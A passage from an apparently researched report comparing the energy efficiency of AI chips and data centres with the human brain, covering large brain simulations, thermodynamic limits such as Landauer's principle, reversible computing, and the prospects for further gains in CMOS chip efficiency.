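| AI site, FP16 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 0.3 | 31 | 3,100 |
| AI site, FP8 | 7 × 10^12 | 0.07 | 7 | 710 |
| AI site, FP4 (dense) | 1.4 × 10^13 | 0.04 | 3.6 | 360 |
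| AI site, FP4 (sparse) | 2 × 10^13 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 250 |

The choice of numerical precision changes the comparison about a thousandfold on the same chips, and uncertainty about the brain changes it ten-thousandfold. At dense FP4, the brain is about three times as efficient as the site under the middle estimate of the brain's computation, but the site is 28 times as efficient as the brain under the low estimate. If matching the brain took more than 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely, the brain would be more than three million times as efficient.

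Two adjustments change this comparison in opposite directions. Chips rarely reach their peak rate, and at 40% utilisation the brain's efficiency advantage at dense FP4 rises from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 9. But the site's 100 MW includes its cooling and networks, while the brain's 20 watts exclude the heart, lungs and gut that supply it. A resting body uses about 100 watts. Counting all of that lowers the brain's efficiency to 10^13 FLOP per joule, slightly below the site's dense FP4 rating.

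Chips seem to do about as much low-precision arithmetic per joule as the brain, though this comparison could be off by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction. They are not a million times worse unless the brain does far more computing than the mechanistic estimate allows.

Confusion over precision also distorts comparisons between machines. The 500 ranked supercomputers together do 19.57 exaFLOP/s on HPL, as Tom's Hardware reports. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) quotes an official who puts China's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,592 exaflops, over a hundred times as much. The article warns that this figure does not use the double precision of the TOP500. AI companies mostly leave their machines off the list. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the two largest known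 AI sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, have the combined capacity of 2.1 million H100 accelerators. At about 10^15 FLOP/s per H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, their total is also about a hundred times the list's double-precision total.

### Bytes per joule

Arithmetic per joule leaves out the energy needed to supply the arithmetic units with numbers. Suppose a network has as many weights as the brain has synapses, 10^14 by the low estimate, and stores each weight in one byte. It reads each weight once a second, because an average neuron probably fires about that often at most. Reading 10^14 bytes per second on the brain's 20 watts would require 5 × 10^12 bytes per joule. NVIDIA's site has 800 PB/s of memory bandwidth on 100 MW, or 8 × 10^9 bytes per joule, so the brain is about 600 times more efficient by this measure.

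The size of the brain's lead also depends on the inputs, though the brain stays ahead in every case. If neurons fire only once every ten seconds, the lead drops to a factor of about 60, and storing each weight in four bits halves that to about 30. If 10^15 synapses each fire once a second, the lead rises to a factor of about 6,000. That last combination is hard to believe given the brain's energy budget, so a factor between 30 and 600 seems more likely.

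A synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place, so the brain does not move these bytes. A chip has to bring each weight from its memory to an arithmetic unit, and the 5 × 10^12 figure is the traffic it would need to do the same job.

A chip can reduce memory traffic by running many copies of a network side by side, fetching each weight once and using it for all of them. Brains cannot share synapses in this way. If a hundred copies shared every read, the traffic per copy would fall a hundredfold and the brain's lead would drop from a factor of 600 to a factor of six. A copy running alone saves nothing, so sharing favours a large group of copies over a single fast copy.

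### How many racks hold one brain-sized network?

A neural network with 10^14 weights takes up 100 terabytes at one byte per weight. The reference rack has 20.7 TB of high-bandwidth memory, so the network needs five racks. At the site's average of 180 kilowatts per rack, they draw 900 kilowatts, as much as 45,000 brains.

Those five racks would be underused if they ran the network at the brain's pace. Together they can read 7,000 TB/s, enough to go through every weight 70 times a second, and their peak FP8 arithmetic is about 6,300 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The machine is so large because it needs enough memory to hold the weights. Its owner can recover some of the cost by running the network faster than a brain or running several copies on the same weights, as far as the links between racks allow.

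The number of racks depends on the assumptions at least as much as the other figures do. Four-bit weights fit in three racks, while 10^15 one-byte weights need 49. Each rack also has up to 54 TB of slower, ordinary memory attached to its general-purpose processors, and with that memory the original 100 TB could fit in two racks.

The wiring is a more serious complication. In most artificial networks the weights form full tables, so a weight's position shows which two units it connects. In the brain, only about one in 70 million possible pairs of neurons is connected. A full table would be nearly all zeros, so a program has to store an address with each synapse instead. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits. Adding this address to each one-byte weight raises the total to about 560 TB, or 28 racks.

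An actual simulation needed more than that. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine. The model needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, each with 576 GB of memory. It may therefore have used as much as 2,650 TB, or 27 bytes per synapse, and 129 of NVIDIA's racks would be needed to hold that much.

### What scattered data costs

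The HPCG benchmark gives an idea of how badly ordinary machines handle scattered data. The HPL benchmark solves a *dense* system of equations, in which every unknown appears in every equation, so the machine can load a block of numbers and use each of them many times. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) explains that HPCG solves *sparse* systems, in which most of the entries are zero. The processor uses each number only a few times before it has to fetch another, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

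LineShine, El Capitan and Frontier each reach about 1% of their HPL speed on HPCG, and Aurora reaches 0.6%. Fugaku, an older machine, reaches 3.6%. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) results, El Capitan is therefore only 9% faster than Fugaku, although it is four times as fast on HPL. Several years of progress in arithmetic have done very little to speed up this kind of work.

Feng and colleagues' simulation suggests that HPCG is a good guide to the performance of brain-like networks, even though HPCG uses FP64 and contains no neurons. Their program sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s on 18,432 nodes, or 1.1% of the nodes' combined peak of about 2,220 petaFLOP/s.

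They trace the loss to several causes. When a simulated neuron fires, the program has to find its synapses and update thousands of neurons scattered through memory, doing very little arithmetic for each one it fetches. The messages between processes are also small, averaging 357 bytes. Network links need packets of several kilobytes to run at full speed, so a message sent alone would use about 4% of a link's bandwidth. Feng and colleagues bundle messages that are heading the same way. They also take advantage of the time real spikes take to travel, by letting a spike that is due many steps later cross the network while the processors do other work. Bundling and scheduling made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication software.

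AI developers avoid most of this penalty by designing networks as dense tables, or as a set of dense blocks of which only some run at a time, but these networks do many multiplications that a brain would skip. Nothing in current AI suggests that human-level ability depends on wiring as sparse and irregular as the brain's, but if it does, the FP4 rows in the comparison above overstate the capacity of chips by a large factor.

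### Simulating a brain

Brain simulations differ in how many neurons they contain and how detailed each neuron is. The simplest treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The most detailed divide it into many electrical compartments.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Model of a neuron | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | 40 minutes |
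| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | About 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | At most 32 seconds |
| JUPITER (demonstration of scale) | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Not given |
| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Not given |

The 2013 run used 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer. RIKEN (2013), the institute that hosted the machine, said that the network was 1% the size of the brain's and that its neurons were connected at random. A simulation's speed depends as much on how often the neurons fire as on the size of the network. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an earlier cat-scale network that ran about 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second of average activity, so doubling the firing rate would have doubled the run time.

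Memory was the other obstacle. NEST, the program used for the K computer run, kept some data about every neuron on every node. This would have exhausted the memory of even the exascale machines then planned, according to TOP500's *Software Breakthrough Paves the Way for Full Brain Simulations on Exascale Supercomputers*. Feng and colleagues store data on a node only for neurons that connect to others there, which cut memory use to 65% of its previous level in a test on a small part of the brain.

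They also use a more radical method to save memory. Their model generates its synapses at random from statistical rules, so the program can discard them and regenerate the same ones from a seed number whenever a neuron fires. This cut memory use to 22%. It works only because the synapses never change and contain no information beyond those rules. A network that has learned something has to store what it learned, so it would still need the five racks.

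The mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku favoured detail over size. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model with 86 connected brain regions, built from the Allen Institute's data on mouse cells and their connections. It ran 32 times slower than real time. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side, told GeekWire that this speed was impressive because simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time, even when much smaller.

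The run can also be used to check estimates of how much computing the brain does. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 petaFLOP/s for the run, under 2% of what Fugaku does on HPL. Each simulated second took 32 seconds to run, so it used about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. For the human brain's 10^11 neurons, that gives between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP/s, which is over a million times Carlsmith's central figure but close to the 10^22 that Sandberg and Bostrom gave in 2008 for a model of the electrical behaviour of each cell's parts. The scaling is crude, since human neurons are larger than a mouse's and have more synapses, but it suggests that the 2008 estimate was about right for that level of detail.

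Simulating at this level takes far more energy than a brain uses. TOP500 (2026) lists Fugaku's power as 29.9 MW, so 32 seconds of computing would use nearly a billion joules. A whole human brain has about 9,000 times as many neurons as the simulation and uses 20 joules per second.

Researchers are aiming for a human-scale simulation on JUPITER, using simpler neurons. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that a team showed it could scale a spiking network to match the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, but has yet to run the full simulation. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) identifies memory and processing speed as the two main difficulties in such work. Markus Diesmann, a neuroscientist at Jülich who also led the 2013 run, argues that simulations of this size are worthwhile because large networks do things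 that small ones cannot.

### Matching what a brain can do

Arkhipov warns against concluding from sizes like those in the table that a human-level mind is now only a matter of running the program. He thinks Fugaku could run a detailed model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, but that is a claim only about the computer's capacity. The mouse model leaves out the rewiring that comes with learning, the chemicals that adjust whole regions at once, and any detailed input from the senses. CerebroSim's synapses do not learn either, and its output is a pattern of spikes that resembles activity in a resting or epileptic brain.

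These models lack data most of all. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of work on brain emulation and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. The report's summary, reprinted in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, defines an emulation as a model meant to match a brain's parts and their causal workings at a chosen level of detail. Building one requires recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring and a computer model.

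Mapping the connections in even a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would be expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people check the traced connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons, so achieving machine intelligence by emulating one would probably require automating the checking long before FLOP/s became the limit.

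Max Schons, who led the report, told the Allen Institute for *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that an emulation copies the architecture that gives rise to behaviour, whereas a large language model simulates the brain only in the loose sense that it reproduces some of the results. Catastrophic risk depends on the results, and these have needed much less hardware than a copy of the brain would. Kimi K2.5, a language model NVIDIA uses to promote its racks, has a trillion weights, a hundredth of the low estimate for the number of synapses in the brain. At four bits each, the weights take up 500 GB, which two Rubin GPUs can hold. The model writes essays and computer code. CerebroSim has a hundred times as many connections but does neither, because nobody has trained it to do anything.

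## What limits does physics set on any computer?

NVIDIA's reference site does about 10^13 FLOP per joule, and the brain may do about 5 × 10^13. Physics would in principle allow about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule for a computer that erases bits as it works, as every ordinary chip does. No known law sets a minimum energy per operation for a computer that erases nothing.

### The cost of erasing a bit

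Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a circuit resets it to 0 whichever it held. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this reset must give off heat. His reasoning uses entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in. For W equally likely states it equals k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The reset takes the cell from two possible states to one, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, according to the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, and therefore

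Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Refrigeration does not avoid the limit. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, each erasure gives off a quarter as much heat as at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator needs almost three times that much energy to move the heat into a warm room, so the total energy used is the same as at room temperature.

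Nobody tested Landauer's principle directly until 2012. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe an experiment with a single microscopic particle that could sit in either of two energy wells, representing 0 and 1. They erased the bit by reshaping the wells until the particle ended up in a chosen one. The slower they did this, the less heat it produced, and the average levelled off at kT ln 2. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports the same result, within two standard deviations, for tiny magnets that are closer to a practical memory. A review, *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), adds a test on a single atom and attributes the few claimed violations to misunderstandings of the principle.

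Converting the limit into FLOP per joule means guessing how many bits each operation erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, assumes about ten for 8-bit arithmetic. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases eight bits, and the estimate adds a couple more for intermediate steps.

(3 × 10^20 erasures per joule) ÷ (10 erasures per FLOP) = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule

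That is about 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's chips. The figure of ten is optimistic, because real multiplier circuits create and discard many intermediate bits. Carlsmith's ceiling for current multiplier designs is 5 × 10^17 FLOP per joule, 60 times lower. Present chip technology will probably stop improving long before it reaches either limit, since the Epoch AI estimate that Forethought uses leaves room for only about a 200-fold improvement.

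### Reliability and speed

A stored bit also has to survive random thermal motion. If an energy barrier E separates 0 from 1, the chance that thermal motion carries the bit over it on any one try is about e^(-E/kT). A barrier of kT ln 2 fails half the time, so it is useless. A barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10^-20 joules) fails about 2% of the time, and one of 1 electronvolt fails about once in 6 × 10^16 tries. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about AI and neuroscience, concludes in *Brain Efficiency* that fast, reliable bits need about 1 electronvolt each, or 56 times the Landauer limit. He estimates that a 2021 GPU used roughly a hundred times more than that each time a transistor switched.

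Ordinary chips do lose the whole barrier energy, because they discharge a wire to change its value. The laws of physics don't require this. A circuit could lower the barrier gradually and recover most of the energy. The minimum heat for an erasure that fails with probability p is

Q ≥ kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

If resetting a bit fails 1% of the time, the minimum heat released is 92% of the full Landauer limit, so eliminating those failures raises the minimum by less than a tenth. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) measured the heat from resetting a springy strip with two resting positions and found that the heat varied with the error rate as theory predicts.

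Moving anything quickly through a resisting medium wastes energy. In the slow experiments, the heat above the Landauer limit is roughly inversely proportional to the time taken. The amount of waste at a given speed depends on the device. *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports that one group used quantum tunnelling to erase bits at the Landauer limit several orders of magnitude faster than any earlier experiment.

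### Reversible computing

An AND gate has two inputs and one output. When the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. The controlled-NOT gate, for example, leaves its first bit unchanged and flips the second bit only if the first is 1, so applying it twice restores the original pair. Because it erases nothing, Landauer's limit does not apply to it.

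A long calculation made of such gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates saved. In 1973, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, found a way to avoid this. The machine computes the answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation in reverse, which returns the rest of the memory to its blank starting state. It can also save memory by undoing and recomputing intermediate stages along the way. Under a scheme Bennett published in 1989, a calculation of 2^n stages needs only n + 1 stored snapshots but 3^n stages of work. For 1,024 stages, that means 11 snapshots and about 58 times as much work.

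In electronics, the usual approach is *adiabatic* switching, which raises the voltage on a wire gradually and later returns the charge to the power supply. For a wire with resistance R and capacitance C at voltage V, switching over a time t produces heat of about

(RC/t) × CV²

so taking twice as long halves the heat. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for converting ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones, likewise finds that speed trades for energy roughly one for one. An owner could run chips at a hundredth of the speed, buy a hundred times as many and get the same total output for about a hundredth of the energy. This might suit a large population of AI systems working in parallel, if chips were cheap, but it would be a poor way to build a single very fast mind.

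Adiabatic circuits also need extra wires and gates to undo their results. Charge can flow back to the supply only along a conducting path, and *RENESIS* explains that this path exists only if the circuit has undone the result stored there. A circuit that skips this step loses the full switching energy, far more than kT ln 2. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) predicts that a chip converted to reversible logic will take up more area.

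In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a discussion thread about his claims, Cannell also argues that errors build up in a reversible machine until they are corrected, and correcting them requires erasure. Ordinary circuits erase noise at every step. The unavoidable heat from correction is small if errors are rare. One error per million operations adds about 2 × 10^-5 bits of disorder per operation, compared with the ten bits an ordinary 8-bit operation erases. The circuitry that finds the errors could use much more energy.

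Experiments support the physics for single bits. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* describes a more precise version of the particle experiment, in which reversible operations came close to producing no heat. Evidence from whole chips is much thinner. The start-up Vaire Computing announced a test chip in 2025 that recovered part of its switching energy, but a partial saving on a small circuit is far from an efficient AI accelerator. In 2026, researchers are still working on basic design questions, such as how to time operations to use the least energy, the subject of *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026). Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) reports that statistical physicists mostly regard the field as a non-starter, but that is a judgment about its prospects, and no theorem rules out reversible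 computing.

### Limits on speed and density

Physics would limit the speed and memory of even a computer that produced no heat. The formulas below use Planck's constant h (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds), ħ (h divided by 2π), and the speed of light c.

| Limit | What it bounds | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margolus-Levitin | Steps per second with energy E | 4E/h | 6 × 10^33 for 1 joule |
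| Bremermann | Bits processed per second by mass m | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10^50 for 1 kg |
| Bekenstein | Bits stored within radius R with energy E | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 2.6 × 10^42 for 1 kg within 10 cm |
| Lloyd's computer | Operations per second by 1 kg in one litre | 4mc²/h | 5.4 × 10^50 |

In quantum mechanics, a system with little energy changes slowly. Under the Margolus-Levitin theorem, a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least h/(4E) seconds, where h is Planck's constant, to reach a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the previous one. Hans Bremermann had earlier derived a similar limit on speed by treating the computer's whole mass as energy. Jacob Bekenstein's bound, which came from the physics of black holes, limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold.

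In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd combined such limits to describe the most powerful possible one-kilogram computer. It could reach 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second only by turning its entire mass into energy, equal to that released by 21 megatons of TNT, and computing with the resulting radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. Its memory would hold about 10^31 bits, far below Bekenstein's bound.

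NVIDIA's 100 MW site does about 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second, less than one part in 10^29 of what Lloyd's kilogram could do. Heat would stop a machine long before it came near his figure. If each of the 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would give off as much power as 4,000 suns. Chips also run far slower than the quantum speed limit allows, even at very low energies. With an energy of only kT ln 2, the Margolus-Levitin minimum time for an operation is 6 × 10^-14 seconds, and one cycle of a chip running at a billion cycles per second lasts 17,000 times as long.

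The speed of light, by contrast, already affects today's machines. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and signals in wires travel about half as far, so a signal covers about 15 centimetres per cycle on a chip running at a billion cycles per second. *Brain Efficiency* considers a perfectly dense computer 10 centimetres across that looks up one item at a time, with each lookup depending on the last. Such a computer could do only a few billion steps per second, however good its transistors were. In a cluster spread across a site 300 metres wide, a signal at full light speed takes a microsecond each way between opposite ends, which adds to the delay of exchanges across the site.

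Packing a computer's parts closer together shortens the delay between them but concentrates the heat. Cannell calculates that a brain shrunk to a tenth of its size in each dimension, with the same power output, would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it could cool only by radiation. Pumped liquid removes heat much faster, so this isn't a strict limit, but it shows why shrinking a machine isn't enough to make it very fast.

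### Is the brain already near the limit?

If the brain is nearly as efficient as physics allows, AI hardware can't become much more efficient than the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction, claimed in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions across every stretch of fibre before they can fire again. Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that this estimate ignores the energy that reliable signalling and precise synapses require.

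Most of Cannell's argument concerns the energy used by wires. He divides a wire into segments about a nanometre long, the scale of a single electron's wavelength, and assumes that moving a reliable bit through each one takes about 1 electronvolt. That is roughly 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimetre, or 10 for less reliable signals with error correction, close to what real chip wires use. Applied to the brain's wiring at 10 bits per second, it gives about 1 watt. He then treats each synapse as an analogue multiplier with 8-bit precision. He calculates that achieving this precision despite random noise takes about 100,000 charge carriers, which adds between 0.1 and 1 watt. By these figures, the brain's energy use is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit for a brain of its size.

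The most direct reply to Cannell, DaemonicSigil's *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. It also argues that the minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version. Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of every signal. He considers optical links too bulky for short distances on a chip and superconducting wires impractical, but he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

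Cannell's minimum looks too high even for ordinary wires. An Ethernet link that uses 5 watts to send 10 gigabits per second over 100 metres spends 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, including its electronics, which is half his lower figure. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage. Chips use about half a volt because transistors need it to switch cleanly, but a wire could carry a readable signal at under a thousandth of a volt, using several hundred thousand times less energy. Nobody knows how to mass-produce switches that work with such faint signals, so this is an engineering problem. Cannell's formula probably matches real chips because it assumes similar voltages and sizes, so the match is weak evidence for a law of physics.

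The synapse argument is weak for another reason. In the prize thread, a commenter asked how a signal that takes about 10,000 transmitter molecules, plus thousands of ions that the cell must pump back, could be near the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it, and needs many carriers to do so precisely. But Bartol's measurements suggest 4.7 bits per synapse. That precision takes about 700 carriers under Cannell's noise model, less than a hundredth of the number needed for 8 bits, although he argues that the more precise synapses dominate the total.

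Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is also uncertain. Dividing Forethought's 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule by Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain gives a gap of 600,000, close to Yudkowsky's figure, but across Carlsmith's range the gap could be anywhere from 6,000 to 60 million. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that too little is known about the brain's computation even to state the question precisely. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) reports that Riedel, another physicist, thought it very unlikely that the brain comes anywhere near Landauer's limit.

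The disagreement depends mostly on what counts as a possible computer. If any machine that physics allows counts, Yudkowsky is very probably right that the gap is large. Cannell's conclusion depends on two narrower premises: that future machines will keep losing the energy of each signal in their wires, and that intelligence needs synapses as precise as he assumes. The first is true of every chip now on sale, but an AI that was good at engineering might design chips that avoid this loss.

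Some participants in the prize thread accepted much of Cannell's physics but denied that it makes AI safer. One pointed out that an AI server using a thousand times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts, would cost two dollars an hour to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than the minimum wage. Cannell largely agreed, except about robots, which have to carry their power supply.

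## How much more efficient can chips become?

CMOS is the transistor technology in practically every processor on sale. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that CMOS chips can become at most about 200 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's H100, which is still far below the Landauer limit. Chips may not get near that maximum, because several of the largest past efficiency gains cannot be repeated.

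The number of operations computers could perform per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, a pattern called Koomey's law after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.7 years. AI accelerators have improved a little faster, and Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the efficiency of the best ones doubles every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year in 2026, but notes that demand for computing grows faster.

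Rubin, NVIDIA's current accelerator, offers a check on that trend. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, an unofficial wiki page, gives its power draw as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, depending on the operating mode. The table shows each chip's dense peak rate, as stated by its maker, divided by its power.

| Format | H100 (2022), FLOP per joule | Rubin (2026), FLOP per joule | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
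| FP16 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10^12 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 5 to 12% |
| FP8 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 7.6 to 9.7 × 10^12 | 2.7 to 3.4 | 28 to 36% |
| Lowest precision on each chip | 2.8 × 10^12 (FP8) | 15 to 19 × 10^12 (FP4) | 5.4 to 6.9 | 52 to 62% |

At FP16, the format Epoch AI's trend is based on, efficiency has grown far more slowly than 40% a year. Meta's MTIA chip had already reached 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule by October 2024, and Rubin barely improves on that, if at all. Efficiency has kept up with the trend only for users who switched to 4-bit numbers.

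### Where the gains came from

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist William Dally, breaks down a thousandfold increase over ten years in how fast a single chip runs neural networks. Simpler number formats account for a factor of about 16, complex instructions for 12.5, and smaller transistors for only 2.5. Skipping multiplications by zero accounts for the remaining factor of two.

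Complex instructions save energy because the chip uses energy to fetch and decode every instruction, however many operations it starts. John Hennessy, a computer architect, put this overhead at 20 to 40 picojoules (10^-12 joules) on a general-purpose processor in slides he presented at Stanford in January 2026. A 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules. If each instruction starts one multiplication, 95% to 97% of the energy is overhead, but if it starts a thousand, the overhead per multiplication falls to at most 0.04 picojoules.

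Dally gave newer figures in June 2026. According to a summary of his talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), NVIDIA's chips became 5,000 times faster in 12 years, again mostly for reasons other than smaller transistors. He added one more cause, that NVIDIA now joins several pieces of silicon in one package. Chips also draw more power than they did 12 years ago, so their efficiency has risen less than their speed.

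Rubin and its predecessor, Blackwell, illustrate these causes. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, lists 208 billion transistors for the later Blackwell chips and 336 billion for Rubin, 1.6 times as many. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that FP16 speed also rose about 1.6-fold, so FP16 speed per transistor stayed about the same. FP8 and FP4 speeds rose about 3.5-fold. Blackwell already supported both formats, so the extra factor of two probably comes from devoting more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic.

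Engineers can't repeat most of these gains. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that moving from 8 to 4 bits made training a large model 1.9 times as fast and tripled peak inference speed. In tests on another model, accuracy stayed within about 1% of the 8-bit version. But there is little room left below 4 bits. Savings from cutting instruction overhead end when the overhead reaches zero, and the share of a chip's silicon used for low-precision arithmetic can't exceed 100%.

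Chips more specialised than GPUs can be more efficient, though perhaps not by much. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with the H100. The most efficient, the Cerebras CS-3, uses a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. At its rated peak, it needs 54% of the H100's power for the same arithmetic. Some of that advantage disappears when it has little work to do, because the CS-3 and two other specialised machines drew 10 to 60% more power than GPUs while idle.

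Shrinking transistors is the one gain that engineers have repeated for decades, but it is slow and nearing its end. Epoch AI's older *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that GPUs built on today's kind of transistor will plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in ordinary FP32 arithmetic. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists the Rubin GPU at 1.3 × 10^14, just inside that range, although Rubin needs two large pieces of silicon to reach that speed.

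### Why moving a bit costs more than using it

Ho and colleagues collected typical figures for the energy modern processors use, in femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules). The exact values vary with the chip and the task.

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 fJ |
| One FP16 operation | about 150 fJ |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 fJ |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1,000 to 10,000 fJ |
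| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 fJ |

Carrying all 16 bits of an FP16 number across the chip takes 9,600 fJ, 64 times the energy of the operation itself. Reading the number from main memory takes 80,000 fJ, over 500 times the energy of the operation. A chip that used each number once would spend almost all its energy moving data. The H100 reuses numbers heavily, but at its rated peak it still spends about 700 fJ per FP16 operation, roughly a fifth of it on arithmetic.

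Wires account for most of this energy, because charging and discharging a wire turns CV² of energy into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. One centimetre of on-chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, so charging and discharging it at 0.7 volts takes about 1,000 fJ. That capacitance stayed the same in the industry's roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but they don't shorten the distance across the chip.

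### The ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues add up the least energy that a conventional chip could spend on one 4-bit operation:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

| Input | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Transistor switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
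| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The estimated energy per switch is the Landauer limit multiplied by 10 to 100 for reliability. (The paper's starting value, 4 × 10^-21 joules, is kT rather than kT ln 2, but the error is far smaller than the estimate's range.) The number of switches is based on a compact circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. Its gates need 368 transistors, which careful design might cut to 300. Typically only about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in a given cycle, which gives 30 switches. The pessimistic figure is 3,000, which assumes that all 300 transistors switch and that control circuits multiply the total by ten.

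Figures for the H100 support the tenfold overhead. The chip has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. Multiplying these numbers and dividing by its FP16 speed gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. If a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, each operation uses about 49,000, roughly ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

Multiplying the two inputs gives a limit from switching alone of 3.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per joule.

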